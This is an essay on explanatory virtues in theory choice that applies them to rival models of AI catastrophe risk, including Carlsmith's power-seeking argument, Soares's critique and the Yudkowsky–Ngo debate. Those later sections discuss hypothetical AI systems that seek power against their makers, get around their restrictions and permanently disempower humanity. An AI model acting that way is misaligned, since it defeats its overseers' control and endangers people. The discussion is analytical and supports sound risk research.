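# Explanatory virtues: simplicity, scope and fruitfulness as criteria for rival models of AI risk

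## What the explanatory virtues are and how they conflict

Explanatory virtues, which philosophers of science also call theoretical virtues, are features of a theory, other than fit with the data, that people take to make it a better explanation. The best known is simplicity. Others are scope, the range of things a theory covers, and fruitfulness, its ability to reveal something new. These virtues matter when several theories fit the known evidence about equally well, which happens often. In an example from Quine and Ullian's *The Web of Belief* (1978), someone measures the boiling point of water at various altitudes and plots the results. Infinitely many curves pass through those points, and nearly everyone draws the simplest, though the data don't require it.

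Arguments about the danger from advanced AI have a severe form of the same problem. An AI-risk model is an account of how advanced AI would cause, or fail to cause, a catastrophe. People with rival models look at the same AI systems and the same incidents, and the evidence that would decide between them (a catastrophe, or a long stretch of very capable AI without one) lies in the future. So they appeal to explanatory virtues instead, whether or not they use the term. One side says its model needs fewer assumptions, and the other objects that the model has never predicted anything.

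Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named it in *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). In a passage reproduced in the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, he adds that there is usually more than one candidate explanation, and that nobody is entitled to the inference without grounds for ruling out the others. A hypothesis therefore has to be better than its rivals, and lists of virtues are attempts to spell out what "better" means.

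### Two lists

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew up the standard list. Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had argued that no proof can settle the choice between an established theory and an upstart, and critics took this to mean that scientists choose by "mob psychology". Kuhn replied in a lecture of 1973. In the printed version, Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, agreed that scientists share standards and picked out five:

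- **Accuracy**: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency**: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope**: its consequences reach far beyond the observations that its inventors set out to explain.
- **Simplicity**: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused.
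- **Fruitfulness**: it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed connections among known ones.

Simplicity usually means explaining with fewer entities, assumptions or adjustable parameters. Kuhn's definition is closer to unification, which means showing that seemingly independent facts are connected, but his own main example relies on counting. Fruitfulness also has more than one sense.

The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian also listed five virtues. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, lines up the vocabularies of many authors, and the two lists match only in part:

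| Kuhn | Quine and Ullian | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no separate item | Quine and Ullian start from hypotheses that already explain the happenings in question |
| Consistency | Conservatism | Conservatism is weaker: give up as few prior beliefs as possible |
| Scope | Generality | Same idea |
| Simplicity | Simplicity | Same word, and hard to pin down in both |
| Fruitfulness | no separate item | |
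| no separate item | Modesty | Claim less |
| no separate item | Refutability | Some imaginable event would suffice to refute the hypothesis |

Longer lists exist. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, gets to twelve, including beauty and usefulness in technology.

Quine and Ullian use "modesty" in two senses. In the logical sense, one hypothesis is more modest than another if the other implies it but not the reverse, so "A" is more modest than "A and B". In the everyday sense, a hypothesis is modest if it is humdrum. When a caller apologises for dialling a wrong number, it is more modest to suppose that a finger slipped than that a burglar wanted to know whether anyone was home. Probability theory supports modesty in the logical sense, because a hypothesis can't be more probable than one it implies. Judging modesty in the everyday sense requires knowing what usually happens,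 which people dispute when the technology is unprecedented.

Quine and Ullian say that generality conflicts with modesty. Someone who sees one copper wire conduct electricity and concludes that all copper conducts has claimed much more than the wire showed. Newton's theory of gravity was even less modest. It says that every body attracts every other, so a falling stone is pulled slightly toward nearby mountains, and apart from the tides Newton had no means of detecting these extra forces. Physicists accepted the theory because one short set of laws replaced two unrelated accounts, one for planets and one for projectiles.

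Newton's theory improved on the two older accounts in simplicity, or more precisely in unification. Scope alone would not have been a reason to prefer it, because the two accounts together could explain the same phenomena.

### Copernicus against Ptolemy

Kuhn argued that people can accept all five criteria and still disagree, and the best example is the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Ptolemy's model, from the second century, had a motionless earth at the centre of the heavens, while the model Copernicus published in 1543 had the sun there and a moving earth.

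Copernicus's system predicted no more accurately than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kepler had adopted it for reasons other than accuracy. Kuhn points out that if nobody had found such reasons, nobody would have improved the system, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. This seems a strong reply to anyone who wants to ignore the other virtues and wait for accuracy to decide, since a theory sometimes becomes accurate only because people who liked it for other reasons worked on it.

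Ptolemy's system was clearly better than Copernicus's on consistency. Both were free of internal contradiction, but Copernicus's moving earth conflicted with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly.

Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depends on what one counts. Calculating the position of Mars on a given night took about as much work under either system. But to explain only the rough pattern, such as why planets sometimes appear to drift backwards against the stars or why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared a great deal about this difference. Ordinary astronomers, who computed positions for a living, had good reason to care more about the labour of calculation.

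Kuhn draws two difficulties from cases like this. Each criterion is imprecise, so people can legitimately differ over how to apply it. The criteria also conflict, with consistency supporting one theory and one kind of simplicity supporting the other. Even accuracy, which Kuhn considered the most nearly decisive criterion, can favour each rival on different points. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, had scarcely addressed those weights, but it could explain why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Chemists had to decide which of these successes mattered more, and no further criterion settled the question. Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories, and that two scientists can weigh the same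 virtues differently without either being irrational.

The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks the imprecision is more of the same conflict. If "simple" could mean few circles or little calculation, he suggests in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) that we count these as two unambiguous criteria. We would still have to decide how much weight each should get. His suggestion looks right, though it makes the weighing harder because there are more criteria to weigh.

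If one theory is better than its rivals on every virtue, it doesn't matter how the virtues are weighted. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, an anonymised manuscript, gives the example of Newton's physics against that of Descartes's followers. Someone who cared most about simplicity and someone who cared most about scope would both have picked Newton's. Different weightings can lead to different choices only when one theory is better on some virtues and a rival is better on others.

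### Three theories and a circle

Copernicus's system competed with Tycho Brahe's as well as Ptolemy's. In Tycho's system, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. Galileo's telescope later showed Venus passing through phases that are impossible on Ptolemy's theory, but, as Keas recounts, this didn't rule out Tycho's system or Copernicus's. A third candidate also makes it harder to weigh rival theories, for a reason that isn't specific to astronomy.

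Suppose three theories, A, B and C, come out like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

An obvious way to combine the rankings is majority rule, which prefers whichever theory does better on more criteria, but here it produces a cycle. A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Every theory therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria. Worse, the order of discussion can decide the result. People who compare A with B first, and then compare the winner with C, end with C, while people who start with B and C end with A.

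The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority rule. Arrow's subject was voting: how to turn many people's rankings of some options into a single ranking for society. Okasha noticed that theory choice has the same structure if one treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Arrow's four conditions then become conditions on any sensible rule for ranking theories:

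1. The rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria happen to rank the theories (unrestricted domain).
2. If one theory beats another on every criterion, the rule puts it higher.
3. The verdict on two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on where some third theory stands.
4. No single criterion always gets its way.

With three or more theories, no rule for choosing between them meets all four of Arrow's conditions. Kuhn had complained that there were many acceptable rules and no way to pick one, but if Arrow's theorem applies to theory choice, there are no acceptable rules.

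One could drop the fourth condition and rank theories by accuracy, using the other virtues only to break ties. Many empiricists would accept this, but Okasha objects that real measurements contain errors, so a theory that fits every variation in the data also fits the errors.

Okasha prefers a solution from another economist, Amartya Sen. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, which show that one theory is simpler than another but not how much simpler. If the criteria yield amounts, and the amounts are comparable across criteria, the impossibility no longer follows. Statisticians already use amounts in this way. The Akaike criterion, for example, scores a hypothesis by subtracting its number of adjustable parameters from a measure of its fit (the log-likelihood). Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a fit of −20, for a score of −22, while a parabola has three parameters and a fit of −18.5,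 for a score of −21.5. The parabola wins. If the parabola's fit were −19.5 instead, its score would be −22.5 and the line would win. The parabola fits better and the line is simpler in both cases, so the winner changes only because the parabola's advantage in fit is smaller. Bayesian reasoning similarly combines amounts when it multiplies the probability of a theory before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

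This may not help much outside statistics. Okasha doubts that anyone can compare differences in fruitfulness, and allows that rankings may be all there is for the large choices Kuhn had in mind. Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, objected that comparable amounts are rare, and Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, saw little real disagreement between them on this point. AI-risk models look like a hard case because they are mostly arguments in prose, and it is hard to see what would count as a parameter in them. Even where amounts can be compared, many different rules for choosing between models remain possible, which brings back Kuhn's original complaint.

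Michael Morreau instead challenged the first of Arrow's conditions in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) and again in a 2015 reply to Okasha. A voter could have voted differently, but a statistical model could not have had a different number of parameters, because it would then be a different model. Given theories therefore have only one possible order of simplicity, although their order of accuracy can vary because the data might have come out differently. It makes no sense to require a rule to handle rankings that could never arise, and Arrow's proof fails without that requirement.

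Okasha accepted the criticism but did not conclude that theory choice escapes the problem. Mathematicians have derived Arrow's result from weaker assumptions than the one Morreau rejects, so a narrower theorem might still apply. The economist John Weymark worked out one special case for Okasha, with two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties. Acceptable rules exist in that case, but among any three theories, a single criterion decides at least one pair alone, so the rules do little to balance the criteria. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* cites later work by James Nguyen as showing that the restriction Morreau described does escape the theorem. Morreau seems to be right, at least about Arrow's theorem in its original form.

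None of this helps with A, B and C in the table, because majority rule still produces a circle from their rankings. Morreau's argument leaves room for some other sensible rule but doesn't supply one. More recent proposals, including *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* and Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026), replace rankings with grades. A shared set of grades would break many circles, but someone would still have to decide when "good" on scope is worth as much as "good" on simplicity.

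### What scientists put in print

Philosophers mostly assume that working scientists use these criteria. In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Moti Mizrahi looked for evidence of this in JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals and books. The searches, run on 3 December 2019, covered nine subjects from astronomy to sociology and found publications in which a virtue word such as "simple", "parsimonious" or "fruitful" appears within ten words of "hypothesis", "model" or "theory".

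Scientists invoked the virtues in less than 30% of cases when they wrote about models, less than 20% for theories and less than 15% for hypotheses. Accuracy, consistency and simplicity came up most often. Mizrahi reasons that if the virtues guided scientists' choices, the words for them should be common, so the low counts are some evidence against the philosophers' view that they do.

These word counts are fairly weak evidence. A physicist can reject a theory for being clumsy without using the word "simplicity". The counts can also overstate a virtue's influence, because scientists can mention a virtue without following it. For example, one of Mizrahi's sample hits for simplicity is a sentence from an astronomy paper on compact radio sources, in which the simplest hypothesis about how the sources evolve fails because there are too many of them.

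## Whether a simpler or more unified theory is likelier to be true

Logical modesty, which means claiming less, is the easiest virtue to connect with truth. P(A and B) is P(A) times the probability of B given A, so adding a claim to a hypothesis either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a long conjunction of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

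| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI agents that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than agents that will but look attractive anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
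| Some agents in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% when the report first came out in April 2021, then raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future. Low and high guesses for the premises moved the original figure between about 1% and about 40%.

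The rule about conjunctions also gives a reason to think 5% was too low. "AI causes a catastrophe somehow" is a weaker claim than "AI causes a catastrophe by way of these six premises", so it must be at least as probable. Carlsmith accepted this and called the figure a lower bound. For instance, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made this point much more forcefully. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step something like 50%, so an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ regardless of its subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Soares wanted more use of disjunctions, in which any one of several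 alternatives is enough. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith's model requires all six conditions for a catastrophe, while in Soares's later model any of several conditions can cause one.

Soares also showed that one can instead treat survival as the conjunction. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions then leave a 22.5% chance of survival.

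Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nearly every story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI has to include enormous damage and a loss of human control, so those steps belong in the argument. Survival surely doesn't need all three of Soares's conditions.

Soares is right that multiplying probabilities along one route to catastrophe understates the total risk, but this explains little of the disagreement. In a three-premise version of the argument, Carlsmith's probabilities were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares's were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Both multiplied along the same route, but they disagreed about how hard it is to build safe systems and how well the world would cope with unsafe ones, and modesty has no bearing on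 either question.

We can compare how modest two hypotheses are, meaning how little they claim, only when one implies the other. Rival AI-risk models mostly contradict each other, so usually neither is more modest. Being short doesn't count in a theory's favor either, since a short sentence can claim a great deal.

### Lovely explanations

People often choose between contradictory theories by asking which would explain more. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the standard defence of this habit. His *Inference to the Best Explanation* distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. The likeliest explanation can fail to be the loveliest. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) uses the example of someone explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue",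 which is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing.

Lipton claimed that scientists use an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would provide if true, as a guide to how likely it is to be true. Saying only that scientists infer the likeliest explanation would not explain how they identify it.

Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician who asked why childbed fever was far more common in one maternity ward than in another. Medical students examined women in the first ward after performing autopsies, but not in the second. When Semmelweis made the students wash their hands, the fever declined. The explanation that identified the difference between the wards gave the most understanding, and the evidence also supported it best. Lipton argued that this match between loveliness and likeliness needs explaining. It would be explained if scientists use loveliness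 to judge likeliness, and anyone who denies that they do needs another explanation.

This is a decent argument about how scientists think, but it shows at most that they judge lovely explanations to be likely, and they could be mistaken. Lipton conceded that inference to the best explanation can't solve the problem of induction, because any argument that the method will keep working is itself an inference of the same kind.

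Gijsbers denies even that lovelier explanations tend to be likelier. Suppose a man is carrying red roses. On explanation A, he wanted to surprise his girlfriend. On explanation B, he wanted to surprise her and bought tickets to a Euripides play, then remembered that she hates Euripides, couldn't get a refund, and had only enough cash left for the cheapest flowers in the shop. B is lovelier because it explains why he has roses rather than a gold ring. But B implies A, so B can't be likelier than A, whatever further evidence turns up. Likewise, the details in a story of how AI takes over the world make it more satisfying but less probable than the bare claim that AI takes over.

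### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejected the link between explanatory virtues and truth more generally. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that simplicity and explanatory power are practical merits, which give people reasons to use a theory but no reason to believe it. The idea is much older. Norton (2012), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, recounts how Andreas Osiander slipped an unauthorised preface into Copernicus's book of 1543, telling readers that the hypotheses need not be true or even probable. Osiander wrote that astronomers would choose whichever hypothesis was easiest to grasp.

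Simple theories are plainly easier to use, so the view that this is their only advantage is hard to refute directly. But they may also be likelier to be true, and Osiander's example of the earth's motion counts against his view, since the earth does move.

Van Fraassen's other objection, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), has worried philosophers more. People can only rank the theories that somebody has thought of. As *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* puts it, they may have no reason to think that any of those theories is true, in which case the best is only the best of a bad lot. Gijsbers reports a consensus, which includes Lipton, that this defeats any simple rule of the form "believe the best explanation". Carlsmith had a similar worry about the six premises, writing that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had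 considered.

Lipton still thought that the sceptic had conceded too much. The reply, in Lipton (1993), *Is the Best Good Enough?*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The sceptic grants that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, and denies only that the truth is likely to be among them.
2. Scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, for instance about how their instruments work and which causes are plausible.
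3. If the background theories were mostly false, the rankings would be unreliable.
4. Scientists accepted those background theories because they came out best in earlier rankings.
5. So the winners of earlier rankings must often have been at least roughly true, which the sceptic had denied there was any reason to believe.

*The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism* (2008) defends the sceptic against the charge of inconsistency. The sceptic can say that scientists are reliable only at picking the theory that predicts best, which they might manage even with false background theories. Lipton's reply still seems persuasive for a subject like chemistry, where chemists have tested the background theories for two centuries. But the reply depends on those theories, so someone who doubts them has no reason to trust scientists' ranking of theories either.

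### Fewer parameters

A more precise argument for simplicity comes from statistics. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober pointed out that statisticians already had rules that mechanically favor simple models, and they drew wider lessons about science from one of these, the Akaike criterion. The earlier comparison of the line and the parabola used this criterion, which scores each model as log L − k, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the model. Statisticians usually multiply the score by −2 and write AIC = 2k − 2 log L, so the lowest score is best.

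Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, explains the penalty with a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. One hypothesis is that the bus comes at about noon. Another is that it cycles through exactly those three times. The second fits the data perfectly but will probably predict next week's arrivals badly, because it treats accidents of traffic as part of the pattern. Every additional parameter makes it easier for a model to fit such accidents, which statisticians call overfitting. Hirotugu Akaike worked out how a fitted model would perform on average over all the data sets that the same process might produce. If the sample is large enough and the model includes a true description of the process, overfitting inflates log L by one unit per parameter. Subtracting k corrects for this without assuming that nature is simple.

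The result is about predictive accuracy from noisy data, and a theory can predict well without being true. Norton's example is the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone, which correctly implies that the barren season will return every year. A more basic reason not to read the criterion as a measure of probable truth is that every straight line is also a parabola, one whose squared term has a coefficient of zero. "The true curve is a line" therefore implies "the true curve is a parabola, possibly a flat one", and by the rule about conjunctions the line can't be the more probable hypothesis. A statistician who prefers the line is betting that it will predict better. Here the simpler hypothesis, in the sense of having fewer parameters, is the less modest one.

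Norton thinks that describing the criterion in terms of predictive accuracy understates what it does. If a model contains the true distribution, that distribution would also predict best on average, so a search for the best predictor is a search for the truth. That's correct, but the condition fails if the candidates are a "bad lot", meaning that none of them contains the truth. Norton also notes that when the models share no hypotheses, at most one of them can contain the truth, so the condition must fail for the rest.

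Norton mainly objects that Forster and Sober moved too quickly from curve-fitting to cases like Copernicus against Ptolemy, where noise in the data was not the issue. AI-risk models are even further from curve-fitting, because nobody can observe many worlds with advanced AI and average over them.

### Unification as likelihood

Unification has a stronger connection with truth. Suppose two theories each assign a probability of 0.1 to each of two facts. The first theory treats the facts as unrelated, so the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second traces them to a common cause, so one fact makes the other much more likely, and the probability of both is, say, 0.08. Either fact alone favours neither theory, but together they favour the second, unifying theory by a likelihood ratio of 0.08 / 0.01 = 8.

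A person should multiply their starting odds by this ratio. Someone who first thought the theories equally probable should now give the unifying theory odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. Someone who first thought it one-tenth as probable as its rival should now give it about 44%. A unifying theory often makes large claims, so a low starting probability may be fair, but the two facts can still raise it substantially.

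Copernicus's system had the advantage of explaining why the planets' apparent motions share a yearly rhythm, which was a coincidence in Ptolemy's system. If we observe the planets from a moving earth, each should appear to wobble in step with the earth's yearly motion. Norton points out that on Copernicus's system, one planet's apparent motion is enough to work out the earth's motion, which must then show up in the apparent motions of all the other planets, as it does.

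Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a formula for this. They wanted a way to choose between rival explanations of what goes on inside neural networks, after two research groups had proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. They define the co-explanation of an explanation E as

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

where x₁ to xₙ are the pieces of evidence. The numerator is the probability of all the evidence together, and the denominator is what the probability would be if the pieces were independent. In the example the unifying theory scores log 8, which is 3 in base 2, and its rival scores log 1, which is 0.

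Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "descriptiveness" as the sum of the logs of the separate probabilities of each piece of evidence. Adding co-explanation gives exactly the log of the probability of all the evidence together. That probability therefore already includes unification in full, and a further bonus would count it twice. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen argued that people who add such a bonus and bet accordingly can end up accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

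Gijsbers claims that no virtue makes a theory both lovelier and likelier, but unification in this sense looks like a counterexample. A common cause helps people understand why two facts occurred together, and it also raises the probability that they would. Gijsbers could answer that only the higher probability gives people a reason to believe the theory. That may be right, but Gijsbers also allows that people may find it easier to judge how good an explanation is than to assess its virtues one by one. When a theory consists of prose and nobody can calculate the likelihoods, a sense that it explains things well may be the best available estimate of them. People should lower that estimate if they can't say which facts the theory makes more probable together.

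If simplicity counts in favour of a theory's truth, it has to do so through the prior, the theory's probability before the evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These can rank the same explanations differently, and none is part of the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given the theory.

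### What simplicity stands in for

Norton doubts that simpler theories deserve a higher prior in general. In Norton's view, a preference for simple theories works only where particular facts about the subject support it, and "simple" is a convenient stand-in for those facts. In the bus example, people prefer "about noon" to the three-day cycle because they know that buses run to timetables and that traffic delays them. If they knew that three drivers with different habits took turns, the three-day cycle would be a sensible guess.

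Norton also objects to Kuhn's calling simplicity a "value". He argues that people can choose their values, but they can't choose which criteria lead to true theories, any more than they can choose to make astrology work. Kuhn described how scientists weigh simplicity against accuracy, but Norton complains that Kuhn never addressed whether simplicity leads to truth.

Norton's view raises an obvious question about where the background facts came from. Somebody once had to infer that buses keep to timetables from arrivals that countless stranger rules would also fit. If that inference relied on simplicity, then the preference for simplicity came before the background fact. There is a reason to favour simple theories that needs no background facts, and it would therefore be the best answer to Norton.

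An infinite list of rival hypotheses, with only finitely many of any given length, must include ever longer ones. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, and every hypothesis longer than those must fall below 1%. The same holds for one in a million or any other threshold above zero, so sufficiently complicated hypotheses must be improbable, whatever the world is like.

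This result is real but limited. It allows the hundred most probable hypotheses to be in any order, so it can't show that the simpler of two fairly short theories is likelier. It also depends on the language used to measure length. Norton seems right about the choices people actually argue over, where neither theory is absurdly complicated and which one people prefer depends on what else they believe.

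People arguing about AI risk also disagree about background beliefs. Soares and Carlsmith, for example, differed over whether governments would act after a serious but survivable AI disaster. Soares pointed out that Covid cost around $10 trillion and was a warning about pandemics, and predicted that the world still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, helped to turn countries away from nuclear power. Carlsmith also noted that competition has not led to a race to the bottom on safety in pharmaceuticals, while climate change shows how badly the world can handle harms that fall on other people.

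"Governments will react as they usually do" sounds simple, but its meaning depends on which of these precedents is used. People who call one AI-risk model simpler than another are often relying on such a precedent without naming it. They then need to show that the precedent is relevant, which they can't do by counting assumptions. Lipton's reply to the bad-lot objection is also weaker for AI risk than for chemistry, because it relied on background theories that had already outperformed many rivals.

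## A simple, wide theory against the demand for new predictions: Yudkowsky and Ngo

In September 2021 two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, debated the danger from advanced AI in a typed chat. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a catastrophe and put the chance that some "miracle" would save humanity below 10%. A good part of their conversation on 14 September was about what makes a theory believable. Yudkowsky's theory was simple and very wide in scope, and Ngo wanted to know what it had successfully predicted.

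The theory is that capable minds choose actions by their expected results. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", by which he means a way of choosing, not the moral doctrine of that name. In the exact version, expected utility, an agent gives each possible outcome a value, called its utility. For each plan, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the plan leads there and adds up the products, then picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, plan B has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 6, and failure is worth nothing. A scores 5 and B scores 5.4, so the agent picks B.

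Agents whose choices don't fit this pattern tend to waste resources. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. A trader can repeat this cycle of swaps until that person has no pennies left. Yudkowsky suggested that people would understand the theory better if they worked through a few dozen cases like this.

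Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a large amount of consequentialism in an AI would be very dangerous. The theory predicts that if a regulation blocks one way of making money, someone who wants money will look for a way around it. The fear is that an AI pursuing some result would likewise look for a way around its makers' restrictions.

Ngo suggested that humans still plan well in the modern world only because they can reflect on their own planning, or because the modern world strongly resembles the one they evolved in. Yudkowsky disagreed. "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple," he wrote, and a simple pattern can carry over to new cases that are only weakly similar. As evidence, he cited the Apollo programme, which took humans to the Moon although they had evolved on the savanna, where they had no need for rockets.

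### The demand for predictions

Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because people had usually made the same predictions earlier for shallower reasons. Evolutionary psychology's prediction that humans enjoy sex impresses nobody, because everybody already knew that. Yudkowsky still thought the fact was strong evidence, because if evolution had not shaped minds, organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

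Yudkowsky was right that known facts can be evidence, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on how probable it is on that theory and its rivals, not on when anyone learned it. Ngo accepted that fit with known data counts, but objected that any theory can claim to fit it. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only when people derive the predictions invalidly. Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly.

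I'd call this exchange the heart of the dispute, and Ngo had the better of it.

He said that people have often overrated theories that fit the known data elegantly, and that making falsifiable predictions is about the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can yet check should imply nothing new about things people can check.

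Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major data points about general optimisers, natural selection and humans. He said that people who refuse to reason from those two will end up relying on other theories without admitting it. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out which way is probably north and walks that way, with less confidence than a person with a map. Ngo thought that having so few data points made the lack of predictions worse, since a deep theory of intelligent agency should have led to new insights about the cases we have. The two cases also aren't independent, because natural selection produced humans.

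When pressed, Yudkowsky made a prediction about large neural networks trained until they solve lots of novel problems. He said such a network will tend to assign weights to outcomes, judge the possible paths to them by likelihood, and divide limited resources between conflicting plans by roughly multiplying weight by likelihood. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded. Researchers have since tested parts of Yudkowsky's prediction.

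### A right argument about the wrong subject

Ngo also had an objection about scope. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the better design to improve itself again. Deep learning then produced powerful AI mostly through more computing power instead. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on this neat abstraction in a messy world, and might be doing the same with consequentialism.

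Yudkowsky gave a different account of the mistake. He compared it to a company worrying about how to serve a million users, then failing because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The company's theory about serving a million users wasn't wrong, but a more boring problem came first. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to become powerful, and on his best reply to Hanson. He had missed that Hanson could be wrong sooner and for a duller reason, because applying 10,000 specialised chips to a problem would work. He had offered self-improvement as the way AI would go far beyond human level, not as the way it would reach that level, and he still expected it to happen.

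Ngo replied that the old argument had needed the unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises. This concession is important because a theory can be right about everything it covers and still leave out whatever decides the outcome.

Yudkowsky granted that another surprise might well come before human-level AI. But he thought that expecting one particular helpful surprise was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. That is a good answer to someone who is counting on such a surprise. But Ngo needed to show only that the chance of another surprise should make people less confident in any forecast built on one abstraction.

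### Prediction against accommodation

Philosophers have long argued over whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means fitting the theory to evidence already in hand. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first makes a prediction and tests it successfully. The second collects evidence and then alters a theory to fit it. The third secretly collects evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" the same result. Most people feel that the third scientist's lie matters, but if accommodation were as good as prediction, the lie would not affect how well the evidence supports the theory.

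The best explanation is that accommodation leaves room for ad hoc fitting, as with the bus hypothesis that matched three arrival times exactly. Statisticians can penalise this by counting parameters, but Douglas and Magnus point out that nobody has such a formula for explanatory theories, so we have to rely on successful predictions instead. When chemists discovered argon, for example, it had no place in Mendeleev's periodic table, so they added a column for it. They soon used the new column to predict neon and other gases successfully, which was evidence that it was more than an ad hoc way to save the table.

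Most philosophers now count a prediction as novel if nobody used the predicted fact to construct the theory, even if the fact was already known. This helps Yudkowsky to some extent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for expected utility in the 1940s, so they can't have fitted the mathematics to the Moon landings. But Yudkowsky knew what humans had done when he claimed that hard enough training produces minds that roughly follow this mathematics, so for that claim the Moon landings look more like accommodation than novel prediction.

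Predicting evidence in advance adds little support to a theory that could not have been adjusted to fit it. Someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres can conclude that it is about that wide without having guessed the width beforehand. Someone who could see exactly how far a theory had been adjusted to the evidence would learn little from knowing whether the theory or the evidence came first. Successful predictions can also be flukes. Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of planetary orbits with no mechanism behind it, correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid belt, but Neptune turned out to be far from where the formula put it.

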